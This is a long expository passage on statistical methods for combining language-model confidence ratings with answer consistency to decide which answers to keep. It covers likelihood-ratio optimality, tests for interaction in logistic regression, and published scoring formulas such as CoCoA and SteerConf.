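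This is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. The lemma shows that, among tests that reject a true hypothesis equally often, the test based on the likelihood ratio accepts a false hypothesis least often. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the lemma to selective answering, with "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong" as the hypotheses. Among all rules that keep the same share of right answers, a threshold on the likelihood ratio keeps the fewest wrong ones. Any score that ranks answers in the same order as the likelihood ratio does equally well. The probability of being right is such a score, because it rises with the odds, which equal the likelihood ratio times prior odds that are the same for every answer.

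McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, had already applied the lemma to combinations of medical tests. Several markers for cancer existed, but none was accurate enough on its own to screen a whole population. McIntosh and Pepe proved that the best way to combine markers is the "risk score", the probability of disease given all of them, because its ROC curve is the highest possible at every point. For selected answers, this curve plots the share of right answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept, and AUROC is the area under it. Unlike Chow's rule, the result doesn't require anyone to specify how bad errors are.

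*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) has a short proof for the more general case in which some answers are more valuable, or more harmful if wrong, than others. Let r be the expected reward from keeping an answer and l the expected harm. The aim is to maximize average reward while keeping average harm within a limit α. The best rule, b\*, keeps an answer (b\* = 1) when l/r is at most a cutoff c and withholds it (b\* = 0) otherwise, with c set so that average harm equals α.

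To see why, compare it with any other rule b that stays within the budget. For every answer,

(l − c·r)(b\* − b) ≤ 0

If l/r is below c, the first factor is negative, and the second can't be negative because b\* keeps the answer. If l/r is above c, the first factor is positive, and the second can't be positive because b\* withholds the answer. Averaging over all answers and rearranging gives

c · E[r(b\* − b)] ≥ E[l(b\* − b)] ≥ 0

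The last step holds because b\* uses the full budget and b uses no more. The average reward from b\* is therefore at least as high as from b. If every kept answer earns a reward of 1 and its harm is its probability of error, the rule keeps the answers most likely to be right. The proof assumes that no two answers tie. With only four groups, as in the tables, answers within a group do tie, so an operator would have to choose among them at random to reach an exact coverage.

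In the first table, the best order puts answers with both signals high first, then those with only consistency high, then those with only confidence high, and finally those with neither. Its AUROC is 0.785, compared with 0.725 for consistency alone. In the second table, the best order has an AUROC of 0.77, so combining the signals still helps when they share many errors, even though the joint filter does worse than consistency alone. The gain comes from ranking the inconsistent answers, which the joint filter discards. Confidence adds nothing at exactly 61.5% coverage, where the best rule in either table keeps all the consistent answers and no others.

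A joint filter only approximates the best rule because it ignores how far each signal is above or below its threshold. In the telegraph example, the thresholds are 0.8 for consistency and 85 for confidence. Suppose one answer exactly meets both, with likelihood ratios of 1.5 for consistency and 1.2 for confidence. Another is unanimous but has a confidence rating of 80, with ratios of 4 and 0.9. If the signals are independent and the prior odds are 2.33, the first answer has an 81% chance of being right and the second 89%, yet the joint filter keeps the first and withholds the second. A combined score can let a very high value on one signal make up for a slightly low value on the other.

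Adding the two scores is enough for this if the signals are independent and each score is the logarithm of its signal's likelihood ratio, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Heng and Soh use a similar argument to justify adding two scores in image classification. If the signals are dependent, a sum can rank answers in the wrong order. In the second table, the answers most likely to be right are consistent but have low confidence, and a score that rises with both signals can't rank them first.

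However, the 87.5% accuracy of that group is based on 120 answers and has a standard error of about 3 points. The group's true accuracy could easily be no better than the 84.8% accuracy of answers that are high on both signals. The optimality result applies to the true probabilities, but an operator can only estimate these from questions with known answers. McIntosh and Pepe recommend estimating the risk score by regression on a yes-or-no outcome, which they say gives suitable weights "at least in large samples". With few labelled questions, a simple rule may do as well as a flexible one that fits the noise.

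### Confidence as a reading of consistency

Research on human confidence gives a reason to expect the two signals to overlap. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that a person facing a question with two possible answers brings to mind a handful of considerations, associations and hunches, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more strongly they agree. Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, describe this as using reliability as a cue for validity, meaning that people treat the likelihood that they would choose the same answer again as evidence that it is right.

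Koriat calculates the model's predictions for samples of about seven considerations. If 70% of the considerations a person might think of favour answer A, a sample of seven will lead to A 87% of the time. At least six of the seven will favour A in 33% of samples, but B in only 0.4%. People should therefore be more confident in their usual answer than in their less common one.

To test this, Koriat had three students match foreign words with their English meanings. Each student worked through the same 84 items 20 times, usually on successive days. For the three students, the correlations between average confidence in an item and consistency in answering it were 0.50, 0.44 and 0.79. All three were more confident when they gave their usual answer. In a larger study, 41 people answered 105 general knowledge questions and later answered them again. They repeated 95% of the answers they had given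 with above-median confidence and 74% of the others.

Consistency is evidence of correctness only where people's usual answers are mostly right. Koriat deliberately included many questions that mislead people. On questions that most participants answered correctly, those who were right tended to be more confident than those who were wrong (the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.47), but the correlation reversed to −0.24 on questions that most answered incorrectly. The same reversal appeared within individuals in two tasks that involved comparing lines or shapes, where people were more confident when wrong than when right on the items they usually got wrong. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of high confidence and high consistency both drop below 1 on such questions. A later section covers why language models make such errors.

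Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out the similarity between Koriat's model and judging a language model's certainty from repeated runs. Researchers in the two fields developed these ideas independently. The similarity doesn't show that a language model's stated confidence comes from a process like the one Koriat describes. Steyvers and Peters note that human confidence is usually thought to involve a separate evaluation of the thinking behind an answer, and that language models may not make one unless prompted to.

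If a model's confidence rating reflected how strongly its possible replies agree, confidence and consistency would measure the same thing. Combining them could still help when there are few runs. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 70% of the time. Two runs will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the consistency score will often be 1 despite the model's uncertainty. A rating that reflected the 70% would show that uncertainty. With 50 runs, the observed share would usually fall between 57% and 83%, and the rating would add much less. This account fits Del and colleagues' finding that combining the signals helped most where their rankings were least correlated. But if both signals measure only this agreement, combining them can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

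Confidence can improve on selection by agreement only if it contains information about correctness that agreement lacks. Koriat found that human confidence also depends on accessibility, the amount of information a question brings to mind regardless of which answer it supports. Some questions made people confident whichever answer they chose. Koriat used the average confidence of people who chose the less popular answer as a measure of accessibility. The share of people who chose the popular answer explained about a quarter of the variation between questions in average confidence in that answer. Adding accessibility raised this to about two thirds.

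Accessibility makes confidence partly independent of consistency, but this independence improves selection only if people know more about the questions they get right. Koriat cites work in which giving people more information raised their confidence but lowered their accuracy.

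## How is an interaction between the signals tested?

When the two signals in the 1,000-question example shared many errors, confidence still helped to sort the inconsistent answers but was almost no help with the consistent ones. This is an interaction, meaning that how well one signal predicts correctness depends on the level of the other. A joint filter benefits from the opposite pattern, in which confidence is most informative among consistent answers. Testing for either pattern requires a regression model and questions with known answers.

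### Correlation, added value and interaction

Two signals are correlated if answers that score high on one tend to score high on the other, whether or not the answers are right. A signal has added value if it still separates right from wrong among answers with the same score on the other signal. The signals interact if how well one separates right from wrong answers depends on the score on the other. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

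Del and colleagues, for example, set out to study how the two signals interact in reasoning models. They report the rank correlation between the signals, which rose with the number of runs, and the AUROC of their average. The correlation doesn't involve correctness. The AUROC is evidence of whether each signal adds to the other, since an average with a higher AUROC than either signal alone must draw on both. But it can't show an interaction, because ten points of confidence add the same amount to the average at every level of consistency.

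Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had the data needed to test a related interaction. They recorded whether GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 answered correctly, how confident the models said they were, and whether they kept their answers when told to think again, which is different from repeating an answer in fresh runs. On 187 questions about causation, GPT-4o kept 93% of the answers it had rated 95 or higher and 77% of the rest, so the two signals were correlated. They also compared accuracy with each signal separately, but testing for an interaction requires correctness and both signals in the same table or model.

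### The logistic model

The usual model is a logistic regression:

log-odds of being correct = b0 + b1·confidence + b2·consistency + b3·(confidence × consistency)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If each signal is coded 1 for high and 0 for low, b0 is the log-odds when both are low. High confidence adds b1 when consistency is low, and high consistency adds b2 when confidence is low. When both are high, they add b1 + b2 + b3, so b3 is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change.

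A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the data support the product term by comparing the full model with one that lacks it. The analyst fits both models, takes the logarithm of the probability each assigns to the observed results, and doubles the difference. If the true value of b3, the product's coefficient, is zero, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples.

Testing whether consistency adds value beyond confidence requires a separate comparison, between a regression with both signals but no product term and one with confidence alone. A common mistake is to read this added value from b2 in the full regression, where b2 applies only to answers with low confidence or, if confidence is a number, to answers rated zero, a rating the language model may never give. Another option is to drop b2 and b3 from the full regression together, which also detects added value that exists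 at only one level of confidence. With two coefficients removed, the 5% cutoff is 5.99.

### Three versions of the 1,000 questions

The table below shows the model applied to the three versions of the previous section's example: independent signals, signals that share errors, and signals that overlap equally among right and wrong answers.

| | Independent | Shared errors | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
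| Correlation between the signals across all answers | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio for high confidence, inconsistent answers | 4.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio for high confidence, consistent answers | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Interaction odds ratio (e to the power b3) | 1 | 1/9 | 1.02 |
| Test statistic for the interaction (b3) | 0 | 37.4 | below 0.1 |
| Test statistic for the added value of confidence (b1) | 71.6 | 42.8 | 10.9 |
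| Test statistic for the added value of consistency (b2) | 162.9 | 134.0 | 102.2 |

In the independent version, the odds of being right are 0.33 when both signals are low, 1.33 when only confidence is high, 2.33 when only consistency is high and 9.33 when both are high. Dividing the last three by the first gives odds ratios of 4, 7 and 28. Since 4 × 7 = 28, the joint effect is the product of the separate effects, and b3 is zero.

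With shared errors, the odds ratios are 7.2 for confidence alone, 27 for consistency alone and 21.6 for both. Without an interaction, the odds ratio for both would be 7.2 × 27 = 194.4, which is nine times too large. The interaction odds ratio is therefore 1/9, and its natural logarithm, b3, is −2.2. The test statistic is 37.4, and a value at least that large would occur in about one in a billion samples if there were no interaction.

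Correlation between the signals is a poor guide to whether they interact. The signals are most strongly correlated in the last column, yet there is essentially no interaction there. Their overlap appears instead as a weaker effect of confidence at both levels of consistency, with an odds ratio of 1.8 rather than 4. An analyst who tested only for an interaction would find essentially none and might wrongly conclude that the signals were independent.

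### Where the interaction comes from

For two yes-or-no signals, the interaction has a simple source. Let r stand for the number of right answers in a group and w for the number of wrong ones. The first subscript gives the level of confidence and the second the level of consistency, so r_HL counts right answers with high confidence and low consistency. The interaction odds ratio divides the odds in the two groups where the signals agree by the odds in the two where they conflict:

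e^b3 = (r_HH/w_HH)(r_LL/w_LL) / [(r_HL/w_HL)(r_LH/w_LH)]

Collecting the right answers in one fraction and the wrong answers in another gives

e^b3 = [r_HH·r_LL / (r_HL·r_LH)] ÷ [w_HH·w_LL / (w_HL·w_LH)]

The first bracket is the odds ratio linking confidence to consistency among right answers, and the second is the same quantity among wrong answers. Taking logarithms,

b3 = log odds ratio among right answers − log odds ratio among wrong answers

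In the shared-errors version, the odds ratio among right answers is (420 × 35)/(140 × 105) = 1. Among wrong answers it is (75 × 135)/(75 × 15) = 9. Their ratio is 1/9, as before.

b3 measures how the overlap between confidence and consistency differs between right and wrong answers. It is negative when the two signals go together more closely among wrong answers, which hurts a joint filter, and positive when they go together more closely among right answers. It is zero if the signals are independent in both groups, but also if they overlap equally in both. An analyst who wants to know whether the signals share their errors should therefore report the two odds ratios as well as b3.

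### The answer depends on the scale

The independent version has an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds. Moving from low to high confidence raises accuracy from 25.0% to 57.1% among inconsistent answers, a gain of 32.1 points, and from 70.0% to 90.3% among consistent ones, a gain of 20.3. The effect of confidence is 11.8 points smaller when consistency is high because multiplying the odds by four raises a probability less when it starts at 70% than at 25%.

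Both descriptions are correct. The log-odds scale is useful for checking whether a weighted sum of the signals can rank answers properly, which it can if b3 is zero and the other terms have the right form. Percentage points measure how many more right answers a filter delivers for each hundred it keeps. If a paper reports an interaction without naming the scale, readers can't tell which kind was found unless the paper also gives the accuracy of all four groups.

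A reversal, however, appears on every scale. In the shared-errors version, high confidence raises accuracy by 44.5 points among inconsistent answers but lowers it by 2.7 points among consistent ones. The sample is too small to establish this reversal. The test statistic for the effect of confidence among consistent answers is only 0.6.

The form of each signal also affects the test. If the statistical model uses raw confidence ratings, a rise from 50 to 59 counts the same as a rise from 90 to 99. If it uses the log-odds of the rating, the second rise is more than six times as large. The wrong form can create a false interaction, since the product of two correlated signals behaves much like the square of either one. Adding a squared term for each signal before testing the product guards against this.

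### Empty cells and very high accuracy

The statistical model can be impossible to fit when confidence ratings cluster around one value. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In a test of logical arguments by Pawitan and Holmes, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rated all 250 of their answers at 100. If confidence never varies, neither its effect nor its interaction with consistency can be estimated. Consistency scores can also cluster. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had the highest average consistency on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 0.89, but the lowest rank correlation between consistency and the correctness of the majority answer, at 0.20.

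A single empty cell can make the estimate of b3 infinite. Suppose that all 90 consistent wrong answers in the example also had high confidence. The cell for consistent wrong answers with low confidence would then be empty, and both the odds ratio among wrong answers and the estimate of b3 would be infinite. Statisticians call this separation. Software may report an enormous coefficient without warning.

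Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, encountered this problem when they tested whether six models could tell words they had generated from words a user had supplied. One model was almost always right about the supplied words, so the researchers flagged its coefficient as unreliable and did not interpret it. In a second experiment, they measured the association between confidence and accuracy within each simulated session. They could not compute about 5,190 of the 9,600 values because accuracy was perfect or zero, or the confidence ratings never changed. A conclusion drawn from the remaining values may not hold for the excluded cases.

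Penalized regression gives a finite estimate by penalizing extreme coefficients. In its simplest form, for a model with two yes-or-no signals and their product, this is equivalent to adding half an answer to each of the eight cells. In the example with the empty cell, the estimated interaction odds ratio is about 1/450, with a rough 95% interval from 1/7,600 to 1/26. The interaction is clearly negative, but its size is very uncertain.

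High accuracy creates a similar shortage, because estimating an interaction requires wrong answers. If a model gets 97% of 1,000 questions right and the signals behave as in the independent version, the 30 errors are spread over four cells, with about five in each of the two smallest. The 95% interval for the interaction odds ratio then runs from about 0.2 to 5. Adding easy questions hardly narrows this interval, but adding harder ones helps if the operator also expects to use the filter on hard questions.

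### Repeated runs and pooled models

Treating ten runs on one question as ten independent tests makes the confidence interval too narrow. In the independent version of the example, the 95% interval for the interaction odds ratio is 0.52 to 1.92. Entering each question ten times shrinks the interval to 0.81 to 1.23, although the copies add no information.

Real runs aren't exact copies, but they tend to be right or wrong on the same items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a test in which a model changed its verdict between runs on 37.9% of items. Correctness still depended mainly on the item, since whether the model was correct on four runs predicted whether it was correct on a fifth with an AUROC of 0.86.

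The simplest remedy is to use one row per question and mark the majority answer right or wrong. If several language models or prompts share the same questions, a mixed-effects model can keep all the rows. It adds a term for each question to the log-odds of a correct answer, so a hard question lowers the odds in all its rows. The model assumes these terms follow a normal distribution and estimates its width.

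*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies whether user pressure changes the answers of models that handle images, is a good template for this test. Each item appeared under five kinds of pressure, and differences between items accounted for 46% of the variation in final answers on the log-odds scale. A likelihood-ratio test compared statistical models with and without an interaction between the kind of pressure and the number of conversation turns. The statistic was 53.5 for four added coefficients, far above the 5% cutoff of 9.5, so the study reports the effects of pressure separately for each setting.

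Statistical models that include the interaction don't always converge. The rule in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), an analysis of model-written explanations, was to keep the interaction if the model converged, and otherwise to report the simpler model as the main result and test the interaction separately. Sparse cells make convergence harder, so without the separate test, interactions could drop out of the results where the data are thin.

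Resampling by question requires fewer assumptions. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the rows for each draw, refits the model and records b3. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form an interval. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* applied this method to the correlation between consistency and correctness, which remained positive in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Del and colleagues resampled the runs and kept the questions fixed, so their intervals show how much the results would change if the same questions were run again, but not if the questions were new.

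Pooling different models can create an interaction that none of them has. Suppose two models each answer 500 questions. One gets 90% right and is high on each signal 90% of the time. The other gets 50% right and is high on each signal 30% of the time. Within each model, the signals are independent of each other and of whether the answer is right. But the signals help identify which model gave an answer, so combining the 1,000 answers gives each signal an AUROC of 0.64 and produces an interaction odds ratio of 2.4, which would be significant in a standard test.

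The same happens with question sets that differ in difficulty. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore calculates AUROC within each dataset and averages the results. A regression needs a separate intercept for each model and dataset, and usually separate effects of confidence and consistency.

### Thresholds and sample size

Dividing numerical signals into high and low makes the table easy to read, but the analyst has to choose the cutoffs. With five possible cutoffs for confidence and four for consistency, there are 20 versions of the table. Testing each at the 5% level and reporting the strongest result gives far more than a 5% chance of finding an interaction where none exists. To avoid this, the analyst can fix the cutoffs in advance, keep the numerical scores, or choose the cutoffs on one half of the questions and test b3 on the other. A later section covers guarantees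 about a chosen threshold's error rate.

Detecting an interaction also takes more data than detecting a single effect. The standard error of b3 in the four-group model is the square root of the sum of 1/n over all eight cells, so it depends mostly on the smallest cells. In the independent version it is 0.33, about twice the standard error of b2 in the model without the product. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many questions as detecting an effect of consistency of the same size. An analyst would need about 1,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction odds ratio of one half, and about 240 for an odds ratio of 1/9, as in the shared-errors version. With 50 questions, the interval for the interaction odds ratio in the independent version would run from about 1/19 to 19, so a non-significant result would be little evidence against an interaction.

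In very large samples, by contrast, an interaction can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 72,000 observations, Ranjan and colleagues found that the effect of a word's source on accuracy varied with the length of the session (p = 0.010), but the odds ratio was 0.91, which they called negligible in practice.

Their data also show that leaving out an interaction term can hide opposite effects. Across all conditions in the second experiment, confidence was unrelated to correctness. But when the models received no feedback, their confidence ratings were 0.06 points higher on a six-point scale for correct judgments than for incorrect ones, and when they received feedback, the ratings were 0.06 points lower. These small effects cancelled out. Similarly, confidence could seem useless across all answers while being helpful at one level of consistency and harmful at another.

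### Visual questions, one level of consistency at a time

Khan and Fu examined the two signals together without fitting a model. They drew one confidence-based risk-coverage curve for the answers that stayed the same under at least one rephrasing of the question, another for at least two, and so on up to five.

The table shows their results for the model BLIP on OK-VQA, a set of about 5,000 questions that require knowledge from outside the image. The confidence threshold is set so that 20% of the kept answers are wrong. The last two columns are estimates based on their statement that about 40% of the questions had five agreeing rephrasings and the rest were spread roughly evenly over the other levels of agreement.

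| Agreeing rephrasings required | Coverage within the group | Group's share of all questions | Coverage of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| At least 1 | 30% | about 88% | about 26% |
| At least 3 | 37% | about 64% | about 24% |
| 5 | 44% | about 40% | about 18% |

An operator cares about coverage of all the questions. By that measure, the strictest joint filter loses about seven points compared with confidence alone at the same error rate, while requiring one agreeing rephrasing gives roughly the same coverage as confidence alone. A joint filter seems better when coverage is measured within the group, where it rises steadily with consistency.

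These curves show that confidence helps predict accuracy even when consistency is already known. Among answers with five agreeing rephrasings, between 40% and 45% were wrong, but the 19% with the highest confidence had an error rate of only 10%. The curves don't show that consistency helps when confidence is already known. The more consistent groups would have lower curves even if consistency were just a noisy copy of confidence, because they would contain more high-confidence answers. Showing that consistency helps requires comparing answers with the same confidence but different consistency.

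The curves also don't test for an interaction, because the groups are nested. Answers that stayed the same across five rephrasings are also counted among those that did so across at least three, which blurs any difference between levels. The results on AdVQA, about 10,000 questions that people wrote to fool such models, hint at an interaction. At an error rate of 30%, BLIP's coverage was 9% of all questions but only 4% of the group with five agreeing rephrasings, as if confidence worked less well among the most consistent answers. But this 4% is roughly 70 answers, and a second model, ALBEF, showed the opposite, covering 7% of all questions and 12% of the group. Khan and Fu give no uncertainty intervals for these figures. Their sample was large enough for a regression with a product term for confidence and consistency, which would have used every answer rather than only those near one threshold.

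### Stability and a simpler question

An engineer's investigation, posted on a forum in 2026, looked for a different kind of interaction, in which repeated answers are a good guide to accuracy only if the model knows something about the topic. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, estimated the total playing time in one season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered each question five times with web search on, and the engineer ran the whole exercise twice, which gave 64 groups of five answers.

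For each group, the engineer calculated average accuracy and stability. An answer's accuracy was one minus its error as a fraction of the true figure, and stability was one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. A linear fit on stability accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.94), while the models' stated confidence accounted for 2%.

With web search off, the engineer then asked the model a simpler question about each league, which was the winning team's score in a final. Dropping the groups from leagues and years where the model declined to answer left 52 groups and raised R² to 0.995. Several of the dropped groups were stable but inaccurate because the model repeatedly guessed the same wrong number of games.

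Much of this close fit comes from arithmetic. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the other is too low by 10%, 20% or 30%. Average accuracy is then 98%, 96% or 94%, and stability is 95%, 91% or 86%. The single outlier lowers both measures, and the three points lie almost exactly on a line whatever caused the error. The majority answer is correct in all three cases, so the drop in average accuracy doesn't affect whether a filter should keep it. Testing the method requires cases where all five answers agree but are wrong, and the simpler question removed several of those.

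The comparison of R² values isn't a test of an interaction either. An interaction would mean that the line relating accuracy to stability has a different slope where the model declines the simpler question. Testing for that requires fitting a line to the 12 dropped groups as well, and removing the points farthest from a line will always improve its fit. The 64 groups also come from only eight leagues, and the half of the data used to check the procedure covered the same leagues, so it can't show that the result holds for other topics. The interaction would also be between stability and a check on the model's knowledge, not between stability and confidence. The simpler question may still be a useful third signal, especially for answers that are consistent and wrong.

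### The nearest thing to a formal test

No study found so far formally tests b3 for self-rated confidence and answer consistency, although one may exist. The closest is *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026), which reports likelihood-ratio tests of added value. It tested three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B) on three sets of medical, scientific and general questions. A second model, one of two, proposed possible answers to each question, which made 18 combinations of models and question sets.

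They grouped their signals into three channels. Coverage here measures whether the second model's proposals include the right answer, not the share of answers kept. Geometry measures how closely the text of the reasoning approaches one of the proposed answers and how strongly five runs agree. Verbalization is the model's stated confidence, summarized by the mean, spread and minimum of its ratings. They removed one channel at a time from a logistic regression and tested whether the regression lost information. Coverage added information in all 18 settings, geometry in 16 and verbalization in only six.

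Six significant results are more than chance would produce, since 18 tests at the 5% level would give about one false positive on average. But the result probably understates what confidence adds to consistency alone, because the tests measured what it adds to coverage and geometry together. Coverage is an unusually strong baseline because a judge model compares the proposals with the known right answer, so an operator couldn't calculate it for a new question.

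Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also tried replacing the final logistic regression with a nonlinear model, which could have captured interactions among the three channels. This lowered AUROC slightly, with a median change of −0.023. They scored every model on questions held out from fitting, so a flexible model could not gain by fitting noise. The drop is weak evidence against a large interaction, because flexible models also perform worse when data are scarce, and one of the three question sets, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions. Agreement between runs was only one part of the geometry channel, so the test could also have missed an interaction between agreement and stated confidence.

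## How are the two signals combined in practice?

Most published methods combine the signals with a fixed formula instead of the regression. The telegraph question from the first section shows how the formulas differ. Its five runs returned 1858, 1858, 1866, 1858 and 1858, with ratings of 90, 85, 70, 95 and 90. Consistency is 0.8, and the mean rating of the runs that gave the majority answer is 90, or 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any inputs a method needs beyond what these runs supply are invented.

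### Filters, sums and ranks

The joint filter keeps 1858 answers at the earlier thresholds of 0.8 and 0.85. The two signals don't need a common scale because each has its own threshold. With five runs, any consistency threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8 keeps the same answers.

For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest scoring each answer by the larger of its two uncertainties. If each uncertainty is 1 minus the signal, an answer with confidence 0.90 and consistency 0.8 has uncertainties of 0.10 and 0.20, so its score is 0.20. Keeping every answer with a score of at most 0.20 is then the same as a joint filter that requires at least 0.8 on both signals. This only works if the two uncertainties share a scale. Hobelsberger and colleagues measure the confidence uncertainty as the negative logarithm of the answer's token probability, which exceeds 1 whenever that probability is below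 0.37. The consistency uncertainty can't exceed 1, so it would have no effect on the score of such answers unless the operator rescaled the uncertainties first.

The weighted sum used by Del and colleagues is

score = λ × consistency + (1 − λ) × mean rating of the runs that gave the majority answer

With the default of λ = 0.5, the telegraph answer scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85. A unanimous answer with a mean rating of 70 gets the same score. At this equal weighting, one dissenting run out of five lowers the score as much as a 20-point drop in the mean rating, and one out of ten lowers it as much as a 10-point drop.

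Del and colleagues found that almost any λ between 0 and 1 gave nearly the same AUROC, and that performance fell only when one signal was left out. With two runs, this could be largely because the confidence ratings are clustered close together. Consistency for two runs is either 0.5 or 1, so agreement adds 0.5λ to the score. If all ratings fall between 80 and 100, confidence can change the score by at most 0.2(1 − λ), which is less than 0.5λ whenever λ is above about 0.29. Every λ between that value and 1 therefore gives the same ranking, in which answers the runs agree on come first and confidence only sets the order within each group.

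Averaging a question's ranks on the two signals avoids having to convert one score to the other's scale, because ranks depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose the telegraph question is one of ten. On consistency, three questions score lower, two tie with it and four score higher, so it shares positions 4 to 6 from the bottom and gets rank 5. On confidence, seven questions score lower and two higher, so it gets rank 8. The mean is 6.5 out of 10. This method requires a batch of questions, so a program that receives one question at a time has to compare it with a stored set. The ranks also depend on the batch, and the same five replies would rank differently among easier questions.

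Giving the two signals' ranks equal weight can also hurt when one signal is much better than the other. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied models that generate text by refining a whole passage at once. It averaged the ranks from answer consistency and from a reading of the model's internal state, which it used instead of stated confidence. The average clearly beat consistency alone with one extra run, but consistency alone did better from three runs onwards, probably because it improved with each run while the weaker signal kept half of the weight.

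### Weighting agreement by confidence

Ratings can also determine how much each run counts towards agreement. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, divide the ratings of the runs that match the answer by the ratings of all runs:

(90 + 85 + 95 + 90) / (90 + 85 + 70 + 95 + 90) = 360/430 = 0.84

This score is slightly above the plain consistency of 0.8 because the run that gave a different answer had the lowest rating. If that run had a rating of 95, the score would have been 0.79.

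Multiplying every rating by the same factor doesn't change the score, so that kind of inflation does no harm. But the formula also discards the overall level of confidence, so if all five runs agree, the score is 1 whether the ratings are 95 or 20. If a model repeats itself on most questions, most answers tie at 1, and confidence can't help to choose among them as it could in a weighted sum of the two signals.

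Xiong and colleagues' second method, Pair-Rank, uses the order of the model's guesses instead of the size of its confidence ratings. In each run, the model lists several guesses, starting with the most likely. The program then finds the probabilities that best fit these orderings, assuming that guess u comes before guess v with probability P(u)/(P(u) + P(v)). If four runs list 1858 ahead of 1866 and one run reverses them, the best fit gives 1858 a probability of 0.8. This is the same result as ordinary consistency when there are only two candidates, but when there are more, second and third guesses also affect the probabilities.

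### Two kinds of product

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two uncertainties. The first comes from the token probabilities of the answer the system will deliver, and the second is that answer's average dissimilarity to the sampled answers. If the model assigned 1858 a probability of 0.7, the first uncertainty is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. With exact matching, the second is 0.2, because one of the five runs gave a different answer. The product is 0.07, and a lower product means less uncertainty.

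The dissimilarity applies to the delivered answer, not to the question as a whole, so it would be 0.8 if the system delivered 1866 instead. The average over all pairs of runs would be 0.4 in both cases, since four of the ten pairs disagree. Vashurin and colleagues report that comparing the samples with the delivered answer reliably worked better than averaging over all pairs.

Multiplication also removes the need for a common scale. If every token-based uncertainty doubles, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same, whereas a sum would give more weight to the token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues describe their decision to multiply as heuristic, though multiplying did better than adding in their tests. Hobelsberger and colleagues convert the products to scores from 0 to 1 by capping them at the 98th percentile of the question set and then rescaling, so each score depends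 on which other questions are in the set.

An operator without access to token probabilities could use one minus the mean rating instead, which gives 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. Hobelsberger and colleagues considered using stated confidence this way but chose token probabilities, which were less overconfident in their tests and didn't depend on a prompt.

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies confidences, whereas CoCoA multiplies uncertainties. An answer scores well under CoCoA if either uncertainty is low, but it scores well under SteerConf only if both confidences are high. For example, a unanimous answer with a mean rating of 30 has a product of uncertainties of 0.70 × 0 = 0, the best possible score, but its product of confidences is a poor 0.30.

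In SteerConf, each run uses a different prompt. The five prompts range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and the most cautious one tells the model to assign low confidence to most of its answers. When GPT-3.5 counted objects under the ordinary prompt, answers it rated at 100% were right about half the time. Under the very cautious prompt, about 90% of such answers were right. The score has three factors:

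score = mean rating × answer consistency × 1/(1 + σ/μ)

μ is the mean of all five ratings and σ is their standard deviation. If the telegraph replies had come from the five prompts, μ would be 0.86 and σ would be 0.086. The third factor would be 1/1.1 = 0.91, and the score would be 0.86 × 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.63. The mean includes the rating for 1866, which Del and colleagues leave out. Dividing σ by μ treats a spread of 5 points around 50 the same as a spread of 9 around 90, which assumes that ratings have a true zero.

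To pick the final answer, SteerConf maps the score onto the range of the five ratings and returns the reply from the corresponding prompt. It doesn't take a vote, so it can return a minority answer. In this example, the score of 0.63 is below the lowest rating, 0.70, so the formula returns the reply to the most cautious prompt. If that reply was 1866, the system would return 1866 with a score that reflects agreement on 1858. The formula is also undefined when all five ratings are equal, because the range is then zero. An operator can avoid both problems by returning the majority answer.

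### Asking the model for more

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduces BSDetector, which uses multiple-choice questions instead of a numerical rating because the models tested nearly always rated themselves above 90. The model first gives an answer at temperature zero, then answers five more times at temperature 1.0 when prompted to reason step by step. Finally, it answers two follow-up questions about whether its original answer is correct, scored 1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect" and 0.5 for "not sure".

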